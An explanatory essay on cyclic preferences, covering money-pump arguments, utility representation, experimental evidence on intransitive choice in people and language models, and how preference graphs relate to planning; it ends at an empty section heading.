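# Preference Cycles: Greedy Choice, Planning and Money Pumps

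## Preferences, preference graphs and cycles

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. Its basic notion is preference, an agent's comparison of two options. Most decision theorists hold that a rational agent's preferences form a ranking, with one option or several tied options at the top. Cyclic preferences do not fit any ranking. An agent has them when it prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

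*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example of a preference cycle. A person chooses between three cups of coffee, A, B and C, which have one, two and three lumps of sugar. She cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar, to keep her intake down. So she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between A and C, and she prefers C because she has a sweet tooth. Gustafsson adapted the case from one by Michael Dummett. The pattern, in which differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one, goes back at least to a 1939 paper by the economist W. E. Armstrong.

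Each of the three preferences has a sensible reason behind it, and the drinker applies a single rule throughout. She chooses by taste if the cups taste different, and otherwise by the amount of sugar. Yet whichever cup she holds, she would rather have one of the others. The usual argument that this is irrational is that a trader could lead her from cup to cup, charge her along the way and hand back the cup she started with (a "money pump"). That argument combines a claim about what she prefers with a claim about how she acts, and it is hard to judge without separating the two.

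### Comparing two options

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. Whether X ≽ Y holds and whether Y ≽ X holds together determine how the agent compares the two options.

| Is X ≽ Y? | Is Y ≽ X? | Relation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
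| yes | yes | indifference | X ∼ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap (no preference either way) | X ∥ Y |

In terms of choice, X ≻ Y means that an agent choosing once, between only X and Y, would choose X and is not indifferent. The definition excludes indifference because an indifferent agent who has to take something may take X without preferring it. Scholars have long disputed how closely preference and choice are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation in the agent's mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental notion and defining preference through choice, though most economists did not go that far. The dispute matters less for cyclic preferences than one might expect, provided that the choice in the definition is a single choice, with no further choices depending on it.

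A preferential gap is easy to confuse with indifference. Gustafsson's example of a gap is a person who cannot compare an apple with an orange because their qualities are too different. If she has to take one, she behaves much as an indifferent person would. The two people differ when one option gets slightly worse. Suppose the apple now costs a cent. An indifferent person will prefer the free orange. The person with a gap prefers the free apple to the one-cent apple, but still has no preference between either apple and the orange. Gustafsson treats this insensitivity to small changes as part of the definition of a gap.

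A preference graph is a diagram of an agent's strict preferences. Each option is a point, and an arrow runs from the less preferred option to the more preferred one. Pairs that the agent is indifferent between or cannot compare get no arrow. A preference cycle is a closed loop of arrows, such as the coffee drinker's A → C → B → A. The formula A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A lists the cups in the opposite order because it puts the better of each pair first.

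Such a loop must have at least three arrows, because an agent that strictly prefers X to Y has answered "no" to whether Y ≽ X, and so cannot also strictly prefer Y to X. Loops can be longer, but if the agent has a strict preference between every two options, it is enough to study loops of three, because every longer loop contains three options that form a loop themselves. In a longer loop X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ X₃ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁, the agent must prefer either X₁ or X₃ when choosing between them. If it prefers X₃, then X₁, X₂ and X₃ form a loop. If it prefers X₁, leaving out X₂ gives a loop with one fewer option, and the same test can be repeated on that loop. This argument can fail if the agent is indifferent between some options. For example, an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A that is indifferent between A and C, and between B and D, has a loop of four but none of three.

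### Completeness, transitivity and acyclicity

Three conditions on preferences come up constantly in this subject.

- Completeness: for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. There are no gaps.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Acyclicity: if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁. There are no loops of arrows.

Transitive preferences are acyclic. Suppose an agent had transitive preferences and also A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Transitivity would then imply A ≽ C, since A ≽ B and B ≽ C, but C ≻ A means that A ≽ C is false. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

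The reverse does not hold. Suppose a second coffee drinker has the same palate and sweet tooth as the first but cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one (A ∼ B, B ∼ C, C ≻ A). Her graph has a single arrow, A → C, so it has no loop. Yet her preferences are not transitive, because A ≽ B and B ≽ C but not A ≽ C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the same case to a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but has a clear preference between the first and the last.

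Preferences can violate transitivity more severely than this and still contain no cycle. A third drinker, like the first, wants less sugar where she tastes no difference, but when she compares one lump with three, the better taste exactly offsets the extra sugar. She has A ≻ B ≻ C and A ∼ C, so even her strict preferences are not transitive, yet they contain no cycle. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) states that transitivity implies the transitivity of strict preference, which implies acyclicity, and that neither converse holds.

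| Agent | Preferences | Complete | Transitive | Strict preference transitive | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coffee drinker | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | yes | no | no | no |
| Second drinker (taste only) | A ∼ B ∼ C ≻ A | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Third drinker (exact balance) | A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A | yes | no | no | yes |
| Apple and orange | X ∥ Y | no | yes | yes | yes |

The second drinker also has cyclic preferences in the broader sense used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because she can go from A to B to C and back to A through weak preferences, one of which is strict. A preference cycle in the narrower sense needs an arrow at every step.

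The two notions are close, though, because small charges can turn the second drinker's preferences into a full cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson describes how, using a method from Edward McClennen. Suppose the second drinker can have the one-lump cup for free, the two-lump cup for one cent or the three-lump cup for two cents, and that the sweeter taste of three lumps is worth more than two cents to her. She prefers three lumps at two cents to one lump for free. She prefers one lump for free to two lumps at one cent, since they taste the same and one lump is cheaper. For the same reason, she prefers two lumps at one cent to three lumps at two cents, which completes the cycle. The construction assumes that any saving, however small, decides between cups that she otherwise ranks equal. If small charges didn't change her "indifference", she would have something closer to a preferential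 gap.

A preference cycle is a contradiction only if we add the premise that preference is transitive. The first drinker makes three separate comparisons, each between a different pair of cups, and they don't conflict without that premise. Donald Davidson wanted to build transitivity into the concept of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he drew an analogy with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length could mean, and he thought the same of "preferred to". Taken strictly, this would imply that the first drinker has no real preferences among the cups, which is an odd conclusion about someone who can say which of any two she wants and why. The statistician Leonard Savage made a more modest claim. *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* reports that he felt much the same discomfort at finding his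 preferences cyclic as at finding his beliefs contradictory. Many people share that discomfort, but it does not identify the mistake.

### Why no utility function fits a cycle

The theory that cyclic preferences violate most directly is expected utility theory. Let a final outcome be a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about, and let a prospect be a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent conforms to expected utility theory if there is a function u, which assigns a number (a "utility") to each final outcome o, such that for all prospects X and Y

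X ≽ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o under X. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms together entail the theory: completeness, transitivity, independence (roughly, mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers) and continuity (roughly, no prospect is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could not be outweighed).

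The coffee cups involve no chance, so each sum shrinks to a single number, and the first drinker's preferences would require

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

and hence u(A) > u(A), which is impossible. Probabilities play no part in this. Nor do the finer points of the theory, since the argument uses only the demand that the better of two cups should get the higher number. Any scheme that scores options one at a time and compares the scores will fail in the same way, whether the scores stand for pleasure, money or nothing in particular.

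A finite set of options can be ranked without ties, with X above Y whenever X ≻ Y, if and only if the agent's strict preferences contain no cycle. Lahiri (2002) proves this in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications*. The main idea is to remove the options in layers.

1. Start at any option and follow an arrow to a better one, then another arrow from there, and so on. Since there are finitely many options, the walk must either stop or return to a point it has already visited. Returning would mean a cycle. So it stops, at an option to which the agent prefers no other.
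2. Put all options of that sort into a top layer and remove them. What remains is still finite and acyclic, so it has a top layer of its own. Continue until nothing is left.
3. If there are r layers, give the options in the first layer the number r, those in the second r − 1, and so on down to 1.

Suppose that X ≻ Y. Y cannot enter a layer while X remains, because the agent prefers X to Y. So X leaves earlier and gets the higher number. Ordering the options within each layer arbitrarily gives a ranking without ties. For the third drinker, the procedure gives A = 3, B = 2, C = 1. For the first drinker, it cannot begin, because every cup has an arrow leading away from it. The first step requires a finite set of options. Someone who always prefers more money has no cycle, but an endless menu of one dollar, two dollars, three dollars and so on has no best item.

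The ranking respects the agent's strict preferences but may override the rest. For example, the third drinker is indifferent between A and C, but A gets 3 and C gets 1. A stricter requirement is that the numbers also respect weak preference, so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) whenever X ≽ Y. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) shows that acyclicity is then not enough, because no loop of weak preferences may contain a strict preference. The second drinker fails this condition because her indifferences require all three cups to have the same number, while her preference for three lumps over one requires two of the numbers to differ.

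Another way to keep the indifferences is to read the numbers less literally, so that X ≻ Y holds only when u(X) exceeds u(Y) by more than some positive threshold, which can vary from pair to pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that, for finitely many options, preferences have a representation of this form if and only if they are acyclic. For the third drinker, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences exactly if the threshold is one half for neighbouring cups and 5 for the pair A and C. No choice of thresholds works for the first drinker, because her inequalities are already impossible to satisfy and positive thresholds make them stricter.

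### Loops and greedy movement

Most discussions of cyclic preferences rely on two assumptions, which people do not always keep separate. The first is that a rational agent's preference graph contains no loops. The second is that agents follow the arrows one step at a time, moving at each choice to something they prefer as if no further choice were coming. Philosophers call this myopic choice, and algorithms that work this way are usually called "greedy". In the essay *a confusion about preference orderings*, the blogger nostalgebraist complains that people often assume greedy movement without saying so, as though an arrow from A to C meant both that the agent prefers C to A and that it will only ever move from A towards C.

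On a finite graph without loops, a greedy agent eventually stops, by the same reasoning as in the first step of the layering procedure. If the first drinker is greedy and every trade is open to her, she goes A → C → B → A and never stops. The standard argument that rational preferences contain no loops relies on this endless movement, so greedy choice is one of its premises. The definition of X ≻ Y does not imply greedy choice, because it concerns only a single choice between two options. An agent who foresees further choices may have good reason to move against an arrow.

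## How cyclic preferences arise and how often they are observed

The coffee drinker's cycle comes from how she combines two concerns, taste and sugar. Most of the cycles that philosophers and psychologists discuss arise similarly. An agent compares options two at a time, in more than one respect, and judges each pair without checking that judgment against the others. Agents can do this in several ways, some much harder to fault than others.

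### Majority rule over aspects

Edward repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. In it, she is choosing among three apartments she can afford, and she cares about size, view and commute.

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |

A woman is choosing among three homes, A, B and C. She prefers A to B because A is larger and has the shorter commute, B to C because B is larger and has the better view, and C to A because C has the better view and the shorter commute. Each aspect alone gives a consistent ranking (A, B, C for size; B, C, A for view; C, A, B for commute), but her preferences form a cycle because in each pair she prefers the home that is better in two of the three aspects. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in voting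 in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of aspects.

Thoma says that the advantages outweigh the drawback in each comparison. But she cannot be adding up a fixed number of points for each option's size, view and commute, because the totals would be a utility function, which cannot produce a cycle.

Cycles can arise even when the majorities are much wider than two against one. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz gives an example with a hundred options, x₁ to x₁₀₀, and a hundred aspects. Each aspect ranks the options in the same order as the one before, except that the option at the bottom moves to the top.

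| Aspect | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| a₁ | x₁₀₀, x₉₉, x₉₈, …, x₂, x₁ |
| a₂ | x₁, x₁₀₀, x₉₉, …, x₃, x₂ |
| a₃ | x₂, x₁, x₁₀₀, …, x₄, x₃ |
| … | … |
| a₁₀₀ | x₉₉, x₉₈, x₉₇, …, x₁, x₁₀₀ |

Here x₂ ranks above x₁ in every aspect except a₂, x₃ ranks above x₂ in every aspect except a₃, and so on up to x₁₀₀. But x₁ ranks above x₁₀₀ in every aspect except a₁. An agent who prefers one option to another only when it ranks higher in 99 of the 100 aspects will still have cyclic preferences.

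The length of a loop limits how large a majority of aspects can support every step. A single aspect's ranking contains no loop, so it can agree with at most n − 1 steps of a loop of n steps. Some step therefore has the agreement of at most (n − 1)/n of the aspects, which is two thirds for three options and 99% for a hundred. Whatever majority short of unanimity the agent requires, a long enough loop can have that majority at every step.

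### Differences too small to notice

Even unanimity does not prevent cycles if the agent cannot see small differences. Rabinowicz takes a case from George Schumm about three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers some shades to others, but only when she can tell them apart. For illustration, suppose each ball has a quality from 1 to 3 and she notices a difference of two but not of one.

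| Box | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Comparing A with B, she sees no difference in the red or blue balls and a better green ball in A, so she prefers A. Between B and C the only visible difference is B's better blue ball, and between C and A it is C's better red one. So A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The rule behind these choices is about as modest as a rule can be. She prefers a box if it looks better in one respect and no worse in any other, and she never has to trade one colour against another. (If she had sharper eyes and went by majority, she would have a cycle in the opposite direction.)

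The same weakness of perception can produce long cycles. In another of Rabinowicz's cases, people save time by walking across a lawn. No single crossing visibly damages the grass, but many crossings ruin it. Let xᵢ be the state after i crossings. Then x₁ is better than x₀, x₂ is better than x₁, and so on, because each crossing saves time without visible damage. Yet for some large n, x₀ is better than xₙ, because the time saved does not make up for the ruined lawn. Rabinowicz first assumes that the lawn's looks take absolute priority over time, so the lawn-crosser follows the same rule as the coffee drinker. He then allows some time saved to compensate for some damage. The cycle remains as long as the total time saved cannot compensate for the total damage. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who accepts money for each unnoticeable increase in an electric current, has preferences with the same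 structure.

The steps may not really be unnoticeable. If x₀ and xₙ look different, the series must contain a last state that looks just like x₀, followed by one that looks different from x₀. An agent who keeps a picture of the untouched lawn could tell these two states apart by comparing each with the picture. That would give her a reason to stop at that point in the series, even though she sees no difference when she compares the two states directly.

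### Regret and other comparisons with the alternative

Preferences can also be cyclic when they depend on a relation between the two options, rather than on a feature each option has by itself, such as an apartment's view. Edward describes a princess who chooses between two princes by picking the one with the winning boxing record against the other. Prince A has won all ten of his fights against B, B has won all ten against C, and C has won all ten against A. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though her criterion is clear and she applies it without error.

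Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, applies this idea to choices under uncertainty. Someone who picks one gamble over another may later learn that the other would have paid more, and may take that regret into account in advance. A simple version of the theory compares the two options in each possible state of the world:

X ≻ Y if and only if Σ pₛ · Q(xₛ − yₛ) > 0,

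where pₛ is the probability of state s, xₛ and yₛ are the payoffs in that state, and Q turns a difference in payoffs into an amount of regret or its opposite. If large regrets count more than proportionately, Q might square each difference and keep its sign. Take three equally likely states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

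For A against B, the differences are −1, −1 and +2. Squaring them and keeping the signs gives −1, −1 and +4, which sum to +2, so A ≻ B. The differences are −1, +2 and −1 for B against C, and +2, −1 and −1 for C against A. The signed squares again sum to +2 in both cases, so B ≻ C and C ≻ A.

Each option pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so as prospects they are identical. An agent who cares only about the money and conforms to expected utility theory must be indifferent among them. The cycle arises because Q squares the differences. If Q left them unchanged, every sum would be zero. If the agent instead counted the states in which one option beats the other, B would beat A in two states out of three and the cycle would run the other way.

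Choosing whichever gamble is more likely to pay more can produce a cycle, even when the gambles are independent. Suppose that A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. All three pay 5 on average. A pays more than B in five of their nine equally likely combinations. B pays more than C, and C more than A, equally often. This is called the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on it and offered them to people in pairs. For some sets of lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of choice. They report that this held after they considered explanations in which people have transitive preferences but choose with some randomness.

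### Tversky's gambles

That last qualification matters in every experiment on the subject, because people who face the same two options repeatedly do not always choose the same one. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. He then asked whether such preferences could form a cycle, and designed five gambles to produce one.

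| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each prize as a number but each probability only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to judge. Tversky expected some of them to follow a rule like the coffee drinker's, choosing the bigger prize when the chances looked similar and the better chance when they clearly differed. This rule would produce the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a.

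Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose answers leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. Six of the eight had cycles by Tversky's definition, and he found the result statistically significant for five of them. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. All the violations ran in the predicted direction, which one would not expect if the students were choosing at random. Another student described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had formulated it. When asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

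Tversky only wanted to find out whether he could produce cycles reliably, and because he screened his subjects, "six out of eight" is not an estimate of how common cycles are. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. He gave a short version of the test to 36 other students, and 13 met his screening criterion with these gambles. Only six did when he made the steps in probability larger, and eight did when he made the steps in prize money smaller.

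### Cycles or changing rankings?

A person can usually choose a over b, b over c and c over a without having cyclic preferences at any moment. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. She picks whichever place is closer to the room where she has just taught, so her ranking is transitive every day: A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. These are the three rankings in Thoma's apartment case, spread over the days of the week.

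Such shifts can explain only so much. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps of a loop. However often a person switches between rankings, then, the proportions must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The adviser is exactly at the limit of 2. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. But he chooses C over A 30% of the time, and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 is 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce these percentages. For forced choices among up to five options, the hypothesis of changing rankings requires only that these inequalities hold.

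Tversky's first student exceeded six of these limits. For gambles a, c and e, for example, the proportions were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85, which add up to 2.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance alone could easily produce an excess of that size (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight students exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05). They also checked 107 data sets that pooled choices from many people and found four significant violations, fewer than expected from false alarms at the 5% level. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, this time without screening, and added a set of gambles with equal expected values and another with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting data sets (18 students, three sets of gambles),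 two showed significant violations, both from the same student.

Tversky's own statistics have not held up well either. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne, who corrected the test in 1985, found only one of his cycles significant. Their correction was cited fewer than 25 times in 20 years, against more than 600 for Tversky's paper. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it did not consider the hypothesis that people's rankings change. Pooled data have a further weakness, because a group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, say that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant a different true preference order. *Risky decision making*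 makes a related criticism of the 1991 experiments by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, and concludes that neither their data nor Tversky's were decisive.

The evidence for cycles is therefore weaker than people thought, but this does not show that people's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A on half of the days and the reverse cycle on the other half. She will choose each option half the time in every pair, so the three proportions will add up to 1.5 and she will pass the test, although her preferences never form a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but prefer rankings as the simpler explanation. The test also assumes that each choice is an independent draw from the person's possible rankings. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts the test with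 a different way of analysing the same kind of data.

Choice proportions can establish a stable cycle only when they are high. If a person reliably makes each of the three choices in a loop more than two thirds of the time, no mixture of rankings can account for it. Below that level, an experimenter would need to know which choices go together, such as whether the person tends to make all three cyclic choices in the same session. Letting people say that they don't care would also help, because a forced choice makes indifference look like a weak preference, and three near-ties can easily form a loop by accident.

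Later replications have reproduced Tversky's pattern but have not settled what causes it. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* (Ranyard, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reviewed six of them and fitted a model in which people weigh differences in prize against differences in probability. The model fitted most individuals very well, and many of them had majority cycles that it predicted. Changing rankings could also produce such cycles, but they could run in either direction, whereas Tversky's rule implies where cycles should appear and which way they should run. Cycles do appear where the rule implies, which is the best reason to think that some people follow it when the options encourage it. There is much less reason to think that stable cycles are common among options not designed to produce them.

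### Traders and shoppers

Economists have studied preference reversal, which is closely related to cyclic preference. In a standard example, one bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, with a small loss otherwise, and the other offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. Many people choose the safer bet when offered both, yet name a higher price for the riskier one. If these people act on their stated preferences and prices, a trader can exploit them. The trader sells them the riskier bet at their high price, lets them swap it for the safer bet, and then buys the safer bet back at their lower price, leaving them with no bet and less money.

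Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put subjects through a money pump, and their preference reversals subsided. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, likewise report that earlier studies suggest repeated markets erode an otherwise robust effect. It is unclear whether people in these settings change their preferences or only learn to name better prices. Someone with transitive preferences would also produce a reversal by overpricing the riskier bet, so a reversal is weak evidence of a cycle.

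Shopping records allow a similar test outside the laboratory. Economists say that a household reveals a preference for one basket over another if it buys the first when the second would have cost no more. Suppose that soup costs $1.10 a can and beans cost $1.00, and a household buys ten cans of soup. The next month the prices are the other way round, and it buys ten cans of beans. Each time it pays $11 when it could have had the other month's basket for $10. A trader who bought each basket in the month when it was cheap and sold it to the household in the month when it was dear would make $2. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use this amount to measure how serious an inconsistency is. For baskets x and x′ bought at prices p and p′, the profit is

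p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Dividing by what the household spent gives the money pump index, here 2/22, or about 9%. For longer loops, one adds a term for each step.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in an American city, grouped into 26 four-week periods. About 80% of the households (395) were inconsistent between at least one pair of periods. The index was small, averaging about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 on a typical monthly bill of $213. It was higher for older, poorer and less educated households. No trader took this money, and Echenique and colleagues call their "arbitrager" fictional.

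Most of these inconsistencies probably have little to do with cycles like the coffee drinker's. An agent cannot strictly prefer A to B and B to A at the same time, so a household whose choices reverse between two periods must have changed its tastes, made a mistake or faced prices different from the recorded ones. Looking for loops of three and four periods added only one household to the 395. The recorded prices leave out coupons, and when Echenique and colleagues allowed for price errors as large as typical coupon discounts, none of the inconsistencies was big enough to reject the hypothesis that the household was rational. They acknowledge that their test rejects this hypothesis too rarely, but they had to reduce the assumed errors to one fifth of that size before 5% of the violations counted as significant.

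They did not look for loops of more than four periods because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ loops. In a comment on the article, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that finding a household's mean or median index is computationally hard in general, which makes it impractical for large data sets. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) examines what the extracted sum measures and distinguishes two notions of a money pump that correspond to two notions of utility maximization.

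### Language models

Researchers can ask a language model far more pairwise questions than they can ask a person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell as models became more capable and was below 1% in the largest, compared with 25% for random choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between investment portfolios and found that between 95.7% and 100% of triples were transitive, depending on the model. When models judged which of two long answers was better, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These percentages need careful interpretation,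 because changing a single comparison in a perfect ranking can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is that it prefers 0 to 2, it has one cycle of three. If the exception is instead that it prefers 0 to 101, it has a hundred.

Averaging can also hide cycles. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders of presenting each pair, because some models that have no clear preference always pick the option labelled "A", or always "B". *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) analysed each order separately. It asked five models, with reasoning switched off, which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity. In 36 of the 60 sets of answers, the majority choices fitted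 a single ranking, which coin-flipping would achieve about once in 400 sets. But reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. After averaging, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, but it matched none of the separate sets. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that no single ranking with random noise could explain the choices of seven open-weight models, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed, and that a mixture of several noisy rankings often predicted them better. (This test is stricter than a test for cycles, so a model can fail it without having a cycle.) Wasson and colleagues also tried mixtures, but without noise, and only 13 of their 60 sets fitted. It is also uncertain how much such answers reveal about a model's other behaviour. *When Preferences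 Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) obtained coherent rankings from seven models, then promised them outcomes from those rankings as a reward for good writing. Judges preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome to the text written for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is about chance, whereas simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. So even a stable cycle in a model's stated choices would not show that the model would pay to go round it.

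## What an arrow in a preference graph says about action

Preferences alone do not determine what an agent will do. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, Nostalgebraist complains that people nevertheless read an arrow as a prediction of how the agent will move. The first objection to this reading is that the prediction fails even for agents whose preferences form an ordinary ranking, with no cycles.

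### Moving against an arrow

In the example, an agent prefers state C to A and A to B (C ≻ A ≻ B), and it starts in A. It can stay where it is, move from A to B, or move from B to C, but it cannot go directly from A to C. To reach C, it must first move to B, against the arrow that runs from B to A. An agent that plans will usually make this move to reach C, but a greedy agent never will.

Whether it should depends on how much it likes each state and how patient it is. Suppose each step spent in A is worth 1 to the agent, each step in B is worth 0 and each step in C is worth 3. Suppose also that every step of delay multiplies these amounts by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Staying in A for good yields

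1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Going through B and then staying in C yields nothing on the first step and 3 on every later step:

0 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3γ/(1 − γ).

The detour is better whenever γ > 1/3. At γ = 0.9 it yields 27, against 10 for staying.

If the three states are worth a, b and c per step, the detour is better than staying in A when γ > (a − b)/(c − b). If C is worth 1.1 instead of 3, γ must exceed about 0.91, although every arrow in the graph stays the same. So the arrows do not determine what a planner should do, even without a cycle. Nostalgebraist sets this aside by assuming that the agent is patient enough. One commenter objects that the agent might rightly stay in A if the step into B is bad enough, and the formula supports this.

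Another commenter doubted that it makes sense to call C unavailable from A when the agent can get there in two moves. Nostalgebraist replied that the delay can matter. At γ = 0.9, a direct jump to C would be worth 30, and going through B is worth 3 less.

Behaviour also doesn't reliably show whether an agent plans. An agent with γ = 0.2 that works out all the later steps still stays in A because it gives them little weight, and a greedy agent stays in A because it never considers them.

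### What an arrow could mean

Nostalgebraist lists three things that an arrow from X to Y might mean.

- One-shot choice: if the agent could either stay in X or move to Y, and nothing happened afterwards, it would move.
- Choice with more to follow: if the agent could either stay in X or move to Y, and further moves might come later, it would move.
- Wish: if every state were reachable from every other, the agent would not stay in X but would go to Y, or to some state it prefers to Y.

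Nostalgebraist tentatively suggests that the wish and the one-shot choice are equivalent. This holds if the wish concerns only the two states, so that the arrow points to whichever the agent would rather have if it could have either. But the wish as literally worded is not equivalent to the choice. If every state were reachable, the agent in the example would leave A for C, which it prefers to B. The wording would then require an arrow from A to B, although the agent prefers A to B.

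An arrow can also show which state the agent would choose when more moves will follow. On this meaning the agent never moves against an arrow, because the arrows already record the results of its planning. But drawing them requires knowing which moves are available. At γ = 0.9, arriving in B is worth 27 to the agent (nothing now, then C from the next step on), and arriving in A is worth 25.3 (1 now, then the detour through B), so the arrow between them must point to B. If a direct route from A to C opens, arriving in A becomes worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, and the arrow reverses to point to A, even though the agent likes each state exactly as much as before.

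Nostalgebraist makes a similar complaint about plans with several unpleasant steps. If someone thinks of such a plan, this meaning implies that she has come to prefer each step to the one before. Nostalgebraist therefore favours the one-shot meaning, and accepts that agents will sometimes move against their arrows.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction. It defines a goal as a preference over histories of what the agent observes and does. The definition does not mention the environment, which separately limits the histories that can occur. The paper criticises an earlier definition of goals in terms of behaviour because it leaves intelligence little role beyond carrying out the behaviour that defines the goal. This objection seems right, because if preferences summarise what an agent does after planning, the agent cannot also use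 them to plan.

The same ambiguity appears in philosophy. *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022) responds to a claim that Agamemnon and people in similar situations have "quasi-cyclical" preferences. It offers one alternative account for when a preference ordering is taken to rank acts by how good the agent finds them, and another for when it is taken to summarise the agent's dispositions to act. In *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, Sobel (1997) argues that "pairwise preferences", which are certain hypothetical choices, can form a cycle even in a rational agent, but that preferences understood as actual valuations cannot. If he is right, people who disagree about whether a rational agent could have a cycle may just mean different things by "preference".

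### Reward, value and policy

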